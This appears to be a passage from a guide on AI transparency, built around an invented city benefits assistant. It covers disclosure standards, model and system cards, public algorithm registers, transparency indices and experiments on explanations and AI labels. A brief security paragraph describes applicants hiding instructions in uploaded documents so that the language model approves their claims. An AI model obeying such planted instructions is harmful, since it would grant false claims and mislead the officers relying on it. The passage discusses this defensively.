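At the system level, one element that is easy to overlook is a comparison with alternative systems. If the city published the assistant's error rate without measuring how often officers made mistakes on their own, councillors could not judge whether the assistant was an improvement.

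The taxonomy describes what each element means and how it bears on the objectives of different stakeholders. In ISO/IEC's two examples, a customer wants to determine whether a system suits the customer's situation, and an auditor wants to assess whether the system conforms to requirements. A customer would probably start with the limitations and precluded uses, while an auditor would want the records of how the makers tested the system. The standard also includes examples of stakeholder roles and disclosure templates.

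ISO/IEC 12792 classifies information but does not set how much anyone must disclose, so an organisation could classify everything it knows and publish none of it. ISO/IEC intend the taxonomy as a basis for standards for particular industries, technologies or regions, which could fill this gap by setting amounts. In the meantime, a team can use ISO/IEC 12792 to identify what it could disclose and the levels in IEEE 7001 to decide how much to disclose to each group.

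It has two gaps that matter to the city. None of its levels covers a decision about one person, so the claimant's notice falls outside it. It also has no obvious heading for the rule that treats a wrong approval as five times worse than a wrong refusal. An engineer might list that rule under the model's "hyperparameters", the settings that its makers choose rather than ones it learns, where few councillors would look. The city should list it separately, as a policy decision.

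The taxonomy is also available as a European standard, but that status alone does not give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the European edition lists limits on disclosure among its topics (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### When the system or a supplier changes

A disclosure can become false if the system it describes changes. Suppose the city's supplier replaces the model, but the officers' instructions still describe the old model's typical mistakes and the public statement still gives last year's error rate. The new model might be better on average but worse at recognising back payments.

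The transparency criteria for CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics, require organisations to regularly tell end users about changes in a product's behaviour and about model changes that affect how the system shares, stores, uses or secures data (IEEE, 2022). The claimant isn't an end user in the ordinary sense, so the city should tell her about both kinds of change too.

When the model changes, the city should repeat its tests before officers use the new version, then update the register, the officers' instructions and the public statement, in that order. A new subcontractor may not affect the assistant's behaviour, but it changes who can read the bank statements. Changes inside the city count too. If managers cut the officers' time from six minutes to four, the description of how people use the software becomes inaccurate, even though the software stays the same.

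The team also needs to reopen the register when the system's effects differ from the plan. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend monitoring whether the expected value qualities appear in use. If some are missing, or unexpected ones appear, the team returns to the requirements and looks for threats and controls again. In the city, the team would need to do this if the share of claimants who can state the reason for a flag fell from 80% to 65%, even if nobody had changed the code.

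The city should keep every old version of its instructions and notice template, because a tribunal will need the versions used on the day of the decision as well as the case record.

### Withholding as an exception

Disclosure sometimes conflicts with privacy, security or another value. IEEE 7000 helps with these conflicts in two ways, one much more useful than the other.

The first comes from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order. According to Winkler, the standard adopts five of Scheler's criteria. Values rank higher if they last longer, are harder to divide, depend less on other values, give deeper satisfaction, and depend less on a particular person or thing to bear them. The standard's examples are easy cases, such as ranking dignity above being amusing and fairness above convenience. Transparency matters mostly for what it makes possible, so it would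 rank below privacy almost every time under the criterion about depending on other values, whatever the facts.

The standard also suggests that dilemmas may be easier to solve if the team distinguishes the system's defaults from its exceptions. The city can make disclosure the default and record each exception with the item withheld, who it is withheld from, the reason and a review date. This matches Hayes's view that an organisation must justify withholding information. Naming the audience matters most, because a reason that justifies keeping something from the public often does not justify keeping it from the claimant or a tribunal.

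### Personal data

Publishing the city's log would expose bank statements from 40,000 claims a year, and even sharing it with auditors carries some risk. The CertifAIEd criteria require an organisation to log the outcome for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. They also require the design to let users see and control how their data is used. If the city applied the logging requirement literally, it would create a second copy of thousands of people's financial records, which could also be stolen.

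Privacy protects the claimant from other people, so it is no reason to refuse her access to her own record. An organisation that cites data protection whenever it is asked an awkward question is often protecting itself. Councillors can learn most of what they need to know, such as how often the assistant wrongly flags disabled claimants, without seeing anyone's name.

The city can give each claimant her own record, with other people's details removed, and let auditors inspect a sample of cases on its premises instead of sending them copies. It can also publish statistics, but if a table shows that a small district had one claim from a pensioner and that it was flagged, any neighbour who knows she applied learns the result. Merging small groups with larger ones is safer than leaving that cell blank, because readers may be able to work out the missing number by subtracting the other cells from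 the total.

### Security

Winkler criticises the airport body scanner example in IEEE 7000 because its requirement is too vague for an engineer to build from. The requirement should specify, for instance, how much metal the machine should treat as contraband. That figure belongs in the design documents, and an auditor should see it, but publishing it would help smugglers. The invented city has a similar problem, because an applicant could upload a document with hidden instructions for the language model to approve the claim. If the city published exactly how its software detects such text, a dishonest applicant could word the instructions to avoid detection.

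Secrecy can also protect a system that does not work. Spiekermann cites a 2015 report by the news outlet Politico that airport security staff in the United States had failed to find fake weapons and explosives in 96% of covert tests of the scanners. Passengers were giving up privacy for security, and without that figure they could not judge whether the exchange was worthwhile. Publishing the failure rate does not reveal how to get a weapon through, though a rate that high may encourage people to try.

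The city could therefore give an outside security tester full access and publish the date of the test, the general kinds of attack tried and how many succeeded. If the tester finds a serious weakness, the city can reasonably delay publication until it has fixed it, but it should set a deadline, because a weakness that is expensive to fix could otherwise stay secret for years.

### Trade secrets and fear of liability

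The CertifAIEd criteria list "inhibitors" of transparency, including the protection of trade secrets, concern about liability, and attempts to deceive people or hide a system's side effects.

The argument for protecting trade secrets is that a supplier will not invest in a product that competitors can copy from its documentation, or will not sell it to a city that publishes everything. The OECD accepts that transparency does not generally require disclosure of proprietary code. IEEE is stricter, stating that organisations "shall not" use trade secrets as a basis to minimise or avoid transparency. However, it asks for a document explaining the "choices and compromises made" as evidence, so it seems to accept that an organisation may withhold some information if it gives its reasons.

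In the city, most of what matters to claimants does not belong to the supplier, which weakens the argument for secrecy. The city wrote the instructions to the model, chose the factor of five and decided what happens after a flag. It can publish all of these without revealing anything about how the supplier trained the model. An auditor can examine the supplier's documents on the rest under a confidentiality agreement and publish the conclusions. The contract has to provide for this audit from the start, since the supplier has little reason to agree once the city depends on its product.

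Fear of liability, by contrast, leads an organisation to release the bare minimum and protects no one outside the organisation. The city's lawyers might point out that a notice admitting "we counted your back payment as regular income" invites an appeal. They would be right, and the claimant should win that appeal. The lawyers should be free to correct an inaccurate notice, but not to remove a true reason because it is inconvenient.

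IEEE requires organisations to put transparency ahead of concern about legal exposure at all levels. It asks for legal counsel to commit to this in advance and, where applicable, for adequate insurance. Both requirements seem sensible, because insurance reduces the financial risk of being honest, and lawyers find it easier to accept the principle before there is a case. IEEE also counts an absence of court cases about the product's transparency as evidence in the organisation's favour. This could reward concealment, since people rarely sue over information they don't know exists, and an organisation that admits its mistakes may face more cases than one that hides them.

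### People gaming the system

If people know how a system assesses them, some will change their behaviour to get a better result. Suppose the city's software flags cash deposits above 300 euros (an invented figure) as possible fraud. Once the city publishes that figure, a dishonest applicant will deposit 290 euros at a time, and the software will catch only people who don't know the limit.

Officials can easily take this argument for secrecy too far. The eligibility rules are already public law, and the city should want people to act on them. A claimant who learns that the assistant misreads back payments, and so writes "one-off back payment" on her bank statement, helps the city reach the right decision. Secrecy also harms honest first-time applicants most, since a landlord who submits false claims for dozens of tenants can work out a threshold by trial and error.

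A useful test is whether acting on the information would make a person more eligible or help a correct claim succeed, rather than only make a false claim look better. The kinds of evidence the assistant considers pass this test. The deposit threshold fails, so the city can withhold it. The city could publish the fact that it checks for unusual deposits and let an auditor see the threshold. The auditor should also measure how many honest people the check flags, because the public can't challenge a threshold it hasn't seen.

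### Making disclosure to an auditor count

Showing information only to an auditor helps the public only if the auditor is competent, independent and free to report. If the city's own benefits department hires the auditor and can decline to do so again, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the council or an ombudsman should make the appointment instead. The auditor should publish a summary that also lists anything the city or its supplier refused to show. Hayes's concern about expert oversight applies here too, since an auditor who can only make recommendations may have full access and still be unable to change anything.

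### A disclosure plan for the benefits assistant

The transparency manager can put these decisions on one page. The plan below is invented, like the city:

| Item | Audience | When | Owner | Withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the flag, what would change the result, how to contest it | Claimant | With the decision, by the contact route she chose | Head of benefits | Nothing about her own case |
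| Reason for each flag, relevant lines in the documents, typical mistakes | Officers | On screen with each claim; training before launch | Product owner | Nothing |
| Case record, including model version and officer's response | Claimant, tribunal | Within 14 days of a request; kept until appeals end | Head of IT | Other people's personal data |
| Goal of the assistant and the factor of five | Public | Before launch and before any change | Value Lead | Nothing |
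| Error rates by group, compared with officers working alone | Public | Every six months | Transparency manager | Separate figures for groups under 10, which could identify people |
| Threshold for the deposit check | Auditor | Yearly | Risk lead | From the public, because it would help false claims; review after a year |
| Defences against hidden instructions | Security tester | Before launch and at each model change | Head of IT | From the public, because it would help attackers; summary published |
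| Supplier's technical documents | City's engineers, auditor | Before signing and at each new version | Contract manager | From the public, as trade secrets; model name and version published |
| Examples of false reasons | Supplier | Monthly | Head of IT | Real claims, to protect claimants; made-up ones used instead |
| Value register | Auditor; summary for councillors | Yearly | Transparency manager | Interviewees' names, so that people speak freely |

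The row on the factor of five is the most likely to cause an argument. Executives may say that the public will misunderstand it, or that newspapers will report it as a policy of refusing the poor. Neither objection is about privacy, security, trade secrets or gaming. The city should change the number if it can't defend it in public.

The city should publish the plan too, including the last column. If an adviser at a tenants' charity knows that a secret deposit threshold exists and that an auditor checks it every year, the adviser can ask how many honest claimants the threshold caught.

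## Publishing documents about a finished system

In several rows of the city's disclosure plan, the audience is the public, so the city needs a document to publish that information in. AI developers and governments mostly use four kinds of document: datasheets for datasets, model cards, system cards and entries in public registers. Each covers a different part of a system, so someone who opens the wrong one may not find what they need.

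### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave. A datasheet explains why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. It is mainly for developers deciding whether to train or test a model on the data.

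The invented city should write a datasheet for the old claims it used to test the assistant. If officers had wrongly refused some of those claims and nobody corrected the files, the assistant could repeat the officers' mistakes and still score well. The datasheet should therefore record who decided which answers were right. It would not cover what a model later does with the data.

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards soon afterwards. A model card describes a trained model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data behind it, the tests its makers ran, the results for different groups of people, and any ethical concerns. Mitchell and her colleagues intended the cards for a wide readership, including policymakers and people the model affects, but developers mostly write them for other developers. A card also leaves out the setting in which people use the model, such as the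 six minutes that officers have for each claim.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, displays a card on each model's page, so researchers can study thousands of cards. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 cards and found that developers had become less likely over time to complete most sections, even after allowing for the type of model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at only 100 cards but broke the results down by topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs.

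Developers most often document information they can copy from a configuration file or a test script. To list unsuitable uses, they have to imagine how other people might misuse the model, and nobody requires them to.

### System cards

A system card is the long report that a large AI developer publishes when it releases a model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies now do the same, though Google calls its documents model cards. A system card typically outlines the training data, reports on tests for dangerous abilities and tests of the model's behaviour, and describes the safeguards around it. Its likely readers are safety researchers, regulators, journalists and large customers.

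OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduces three models: Sol, the flagship, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rates all three "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. None of them reaches that level for AI self-improvement. The card describes how OpenAI tested the models and fitted safeguards to each one. It is useful to readers who want to know whether the company thinks its product could help an attacker.

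If the city's assistant ran on Sol, the claimant could read the whole card and still not know why the city refused her. The city wrote the model's instructions and chose the factor of five, so OpenAI cannot disclose either in the card. OpenAI also could not report how often officers accept a flag without checking it. OpenAI's tests may not resemble her case, because the company normally runs them outside live use, as it explained in the card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.5*.

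She might not even know which card to read. A second card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers updated models that the company released in ChatGPT that August. Two of OpenAI's other products kept the July versions of Sol and Luna, so the company tells the versions apart by month. If the city's letter named only "GPT-5.6 Sol", she could not tell which version's test results applied to her claim.

### Public registers of government algorithms

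Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their algorithms in 2020. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) surveys the registers that have appeared since, run by national and local governments, universities and civil society groups. A register entry describes a tool in use, so it can cover much that a model card omits, such as who is responsible for the tool and what staff do with its output.

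The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. Each record has two tiers. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard -ATRS-*, the first is a plain summary for the general public and the second gives experts the details. These cover the tool's owner and suppliers, its purpose and benefits, the alternatives considered, human review and appeals, the model and its data, and the risks.

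In December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a record for a case similar to the city's, its Universal Credit Advances Model. Universal Credit is the main UK working-age benefit, and people who cannot pay their bills while waiting for their first payment can ask for an advance. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

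According to the record, the DWP mixes a random control group in with the model's referrals, and does not tell employees that the model referred a case or what risk it assigned. When employees approve a request that the model flagged, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approval. Claimants can appeal the decision in the usual way.

The Department for Work and Pensions withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. They include the architecture, almost everything about the development data, and how often the department uses the model. The department also withheld the model's name and version, although the name is in the title of the record. Some secrecy about fraud checks is reasonable, but a version number seems unlikely to help anyone commit fraud.

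The main performance figure is also less informative than it looks. The DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, but a reader cannot work out how many flagged requests are legitimate without knowing how many randomly chosen requests employees judged to be fraudulent. If that were 4 in every 100, an invented figure, 12 in every 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent and the other 88 would be legitimate.

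A French woman whose advance is late would learn from this record that a model exists and that a person makes the final decision, but not whether the model had flagged her or which characteristics of her claim raised the risk. The employee could not tell her either, because the safeguard against bias withholds that information from employees. The DWP notifies people of automated decisions, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), but does not count these as automated.

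DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals for an extra check. Employees then rejected the two groups' requests at about the same rate, so a larger share of legitimate foreign applicants went through the check. The department found a similar problem for some age groups and promised to retrain the model. The record published five months later links to the assessment and gives the overall verdict of "minimal concerns", but it does not mention these disparities or state whether the department has retrained the model.

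### How many records exist, and how many should

The UK register started very small and has grown quickly. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports seven records in March 2024 and 33 in January 2025, ten of them from local authorities that had no duty to publish. The senior civil servant responsible then promised "20 or so" more for February. The total reached 59 by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

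It is much harder to find out how many records the register should contain. The government promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool within the policy's scope that departments had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that it did. But the target excluded the many public bodies attached to departments, and any tool that a department had missed or introduced later. When a member of Parliament asked how many AI tools central government was using, the minister replied that nobody keeps a central count (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces the answer). So although the government met its target, outsiders cannot tell what share of its tools the register covers.

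The same minister explained that teams must commit to publishing a record before they receive funds for a tool. Official guidance from a year earlier, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. A team that does not commit must explain why, but it is not automatically rejected.

Australia has required most federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). Counting the published statements would not have revealed either problem.

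### Scoring the companies

The best-known measurement of company disclosure is an annual index of foundation models, another term for general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 13 companies a score out of 100. Its indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and the model's use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.

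| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a serious gap because a model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

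The drop from 58 to 41 is partly due to changes in how the scores were measured. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and had to search for information on six companies themselves. Mistral, one of the six, lost 37 points. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Some companies have clearly become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still had one of the three highest scores.

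*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps in safety information for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies gave substantive replies.

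A later edition of *The AI Agent Index* found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries (17%), and for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model do not cover everything that might go wrong, because an agent can delete files or send payments. The first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers write freely about what their agents can do and much less about the risks.

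Both indexes measure disclosure, but neither systematically checks whether the disclosures are true. A company that honestly reported terrible results could score higher than one that had a safer product but disclosed less.

### Spotting a poor document

Blank fields are the easiest failure to spot for a reader who has the template. A completed field can also lack the information it is meant to provide. In the DWP's record, the entry under "Risks and mitigations" names no risks and repeats a sentence from the entry above it about concerns being minimal. Staufer and colleagues use a distinction that readers can also apply: "none" means that a feature is definitely absent, while "none found" means only that nobody could find information about it. Many documents don't make clear which one applies.

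A completed model card will become less reassuring as more developers use software to write the text. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected 4,829 model cards written by people, and their quality varied so much that the researchers had to pick out the best ones for comparison. A generated card may well be more complete than a typical human one, but a complete list of limitations no longer shows that anyone at the company thought about them. Specific details, such as a failure found in testing and the number of times it occurred, are better evidence that someone did.

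A reader can detect late publication by comparing a document's date with the date people began using the system. Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in spring 2025 without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) contrasted this with the company's promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google later published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager" in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. A longer report appeared only in late June.

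The DWP was slower. Its model was scoring requests by April 2024, at least 20 months before the record appeared. In the meantime, someone made a freedom of information request about the AI tools that the department intended to put on the register, and the department refused on the ground that it planned to publish the information later. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, rejected that ground in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025).

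Text for experts is harder to judge, since experts need it. A fair test is whether the opening tells an ordinary person what the system could do to them. The summary of the DWP's record explains what an advance is and then introduces "a supervised machine learning classifier", but doesn't say what happens to a request the classifier flags. Length can also deter readers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by a regular reviewer of system cards, says its writer skipped parts of Anthropic's because it runs to 319 pages.

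Readers can usually identify a stale document by its date or version number. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists when the company last published or updated each card, and readers can filter the UK register by publication date and by whether a tool is still in use. A change log is better, because a recent date proves only that somebody edited the page. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed its corrections there, from mislabelled figures to American spelling. Where the publisher keeps no log, readers can compare saved copies, as ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes doing for the Australian statements.

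### Reputation or accountability

Critics suspect that these documents do more for the publisher's image than for anyone the system affects. The index results give them some support. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the assessment.

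A document can also reassure people who have learned little from it. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens in the country, examined whether the DWP's model discriminates by nationality. After the department showed it classified material, the authority reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That was probably the right way to examine sensitive details. But the authority also cited, as further assurance, the existence of the public record, which has 17 fields withheld.

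Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says model cards provide "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. When British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company replied that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports. On this view, the testing protects people, and a late report does not make a model less safe. That is true, but outsiders cannot tell a company that tested well and published late from one that hardly tested.

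Some of what developers publish is more candid than a pure advertisement would be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a passage added a few days after release, that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Companies also seem to disclose more when outsiders ask for specific facts. In 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after the index team requested reports.

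The critics seem right about most of the documents, but they tend to underrate what a specific admission can do. The DWP acknowledged disparities in writing and promised to retrain the model, so a journalist or member of Parliament can now ask whether it has, whereas a phrase like "minimal concerns" gives them nothing useful to ask about. People who don't know that a system has assessed them are the least able to use these documents, so a register entry cannot replace a notice to the claimant. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that this lack of awareness is common (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

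### A public record for the benefits assistant

The city could adapt the UK template, which already has fields for human review, alternatives and appeals. It should add fields for the goal of the system and for what the city has withheld. The entries below are invented, including all the figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it does | Software reads your housing support claim, payslips and bank statements. It writes a summary for an officer and may recommend refusal. |
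| Who decides | An officer, who has six minutes per claim. In a sample of 400 claims that the software flagged, officers refused 391. |
| Scale | 40,000 claims a year, of which it flags about 2,000. |
| Who is responsible | The head of benefits, with a telephone number and an office address. |
| Goal | To reduce overpayments. The software treats a wrong approval as five times worse than a wrong refusal. |
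| Alternatives | In doubtful cases, an officer could phone the claimant instead. We rejected this because of the staff time it needs. |
| Model and supplier | The supplier's name, the exact model version, the date we began using it and a link to the supplier's system card. |
| Test data | Past claims that two senior officers decided again from the start, with a link to the datasheet. |
| Errors | Senior officers re-examined the 400 flagged claims and found that 60 deserved approval. The first officer had caught only 9 of these, so we wrongly refused 51 people. |
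| Comparison | Of 400 refusals that officers made before we had the software, 40 were wrong. |
| Differences between groups | The software wrongly flagged 15 of 80 disabled claimants and 45 of 320 others. These numbers are too small for us to be sure of the difference. |
| Known mistakes | It sometimes counts a one-off back payment as regular income. Tell us if a payment will not happen again. |
| How to challenge a decision | Ask for your case record, which we send within 14 days, or appeal to the tribunal. A local charity offers free advice. |
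| Withheld | The threshold for our check on cash deposits, because it would help false claims. An outside auditor reviews it every year. |
| Version | Third version, 1 December 2026. We replaced the error figures after a change of model. Earlier versions remain online. |

The first rows and the one on challenging a decision should also appear in a one-page summary for claimants. Journalists and councillors will want the rows on errors and comparison, which together show that 13% of refusals after a flag were wrong (51 of 391), against 10% when officers worked alone. The two samples may contain different kinds of claim, so the assistant did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, those rows give councillors good reason to ask why the city rejected the phone calls.

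## Testing whether disclosure helps the people who receive it

The invented city can send each claimant an accurate notice and publish an accurate record without helping anyone. A claimant might throw the notice away unread, misunderstand it, trust the assistant too much, or spot the mistake but not know how to get it corrected. These failures need different remedies, so a team should test for each one separately.

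| Effect | How researchers measure it | A test for the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the disclosure | Track their eyes, or ask afterwards what the label said | Phone claimants a week after posting the letter and ask what it was about |
| They understand it | Ask them to state a reason or predict what the system will do | Ask claimants for the main reason and mark it against the case record |
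| They rely on the system to the right degree | Compare how often they follow right and wrong advice | Mix claims with known answers into the officers' work |
| They can act on it | See whether they take a step that would help them | Compare how many wrongly and rightly refused claimants contest the decision |

### What early experiments found

For years, researchers built tools to explain machine-learning models and rarely checked whether the explanations helped anyone. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested two widely used tools with data scientists, who should benefit most from them. The tools chart how much each factor, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction. The researchers deliberately added faults to census data on income. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict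 unusually high incomes at that age.

Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model with one of the tools. Only four noticed anything odd about age, and on average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

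Eleven people is a small group, but a survey of 197 data scientists had similar results. About half of them saw charts with labels scrambled so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured people's understanding of a model separately from their reliance on it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its answer. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

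They used three measures:

- *Simulation error* is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at that prediction. A small gap suggests that the participant understands the model.
- *Deviation* is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own final estimate. A small gap means that the participant followed the model.
- *Weight of advice* = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|. If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million, the weight is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.

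People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's answers. But they didn't follow the model more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected it less than people who could not.

The likely cause is too much information. A note pointing out the strange layout almost eliminated the difference. People shown the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where everyone had estimated the prices before seeing the model.

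An officer who can explain exactly why the assistant flagged a claim may still let a wrong flag through. In the city's invented sample, officers overturned 9 of the 60 wrong flags and none of the 340 right ones. A better screen should help them overturn more wrong flags without overturning many right ones. The city could try having officers note their own view before the flag appears, but they have six minutes per claim, so it would have to find time for the extra step.

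### Explanations written by language models

Charts take some effort to read, but a language model's explanation is easy to read and usually sounds reasonable, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it had links to sources. These are the shares of participants who agreed with Theta:

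| What participants saw | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

A good disclosure should raise the figures in the middle column and lower those in the right column. Sources alone did both, while explanations alone made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. The figures on the right are high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so comparing rows is more informative than looking at any one figure.

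Contradictions in explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves, and 69.7% of participants agreed with these answers, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A team that edits every explanation to read smoothly may remove one of the few warning signs people use.

The city's equivalent of a source is a link from the stated reason to the line in the bank statement. The link seems worth building, but 189 of Kim's 308 participants never clicked on a source, and officers in a hurry may not either. Showing the line beside the reason would be safer.

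The experiment also shows why a team should not simply ask people whether an explanation is useful. Participants rated how well they could act on each response. Among responses without sources, wrong answers with an explanation scored 5.3 out of 7, and right answers with an explanation scored 5.1.

A general warning may not reduce reliance much either. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. But those users were still about as convinced that they were right, and no more willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw no banner. The results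 do not rule out a small benefit, and advice about a quarrel is very different from a benefits claim. Still, the city should not expect much from a line on the officers' screen stating that the assistant can make mistakes.

### Whether labels are noticed and believed

The law now requires labels on some AI-generated content, but people can only notice a label if somebody has attached it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded test content carrying standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of it.

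In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces, some with labels. Participants looked at more points on the labelled faces, for less time each, and their brain activity showed an early response to the label. People evidently notice labels in a laboratory, where little else competes for their attention, but labels are harder to notice on a phone screen.

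An eye-tracker also cannot show how people interpret the words they look at. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) therefore combined eye-tracking with questionnaires and interviews in *See, trust, and interact*, a study of AI disclosures with 60 high school students in China. A city without an eye-tracker could get much of the same information from questionnaires and interviews alone.

Believing a label does not necessarily change how people respond to the content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label. The arguments raised support for the policies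 by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label. The labels also did not affect how accurate people thought the argument was.

By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults thought a text less accurate when it carried an AI label. The wording of the labels may explain part of the disagreement. Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than any label the law requires.

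A label may change people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge whether illustrated news posts were true. For false posts with AI-generated images, participants were right 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labels also made people doubt true posts with AI-generated images, and the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false posts with human-made images. Overall, those groups were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones.

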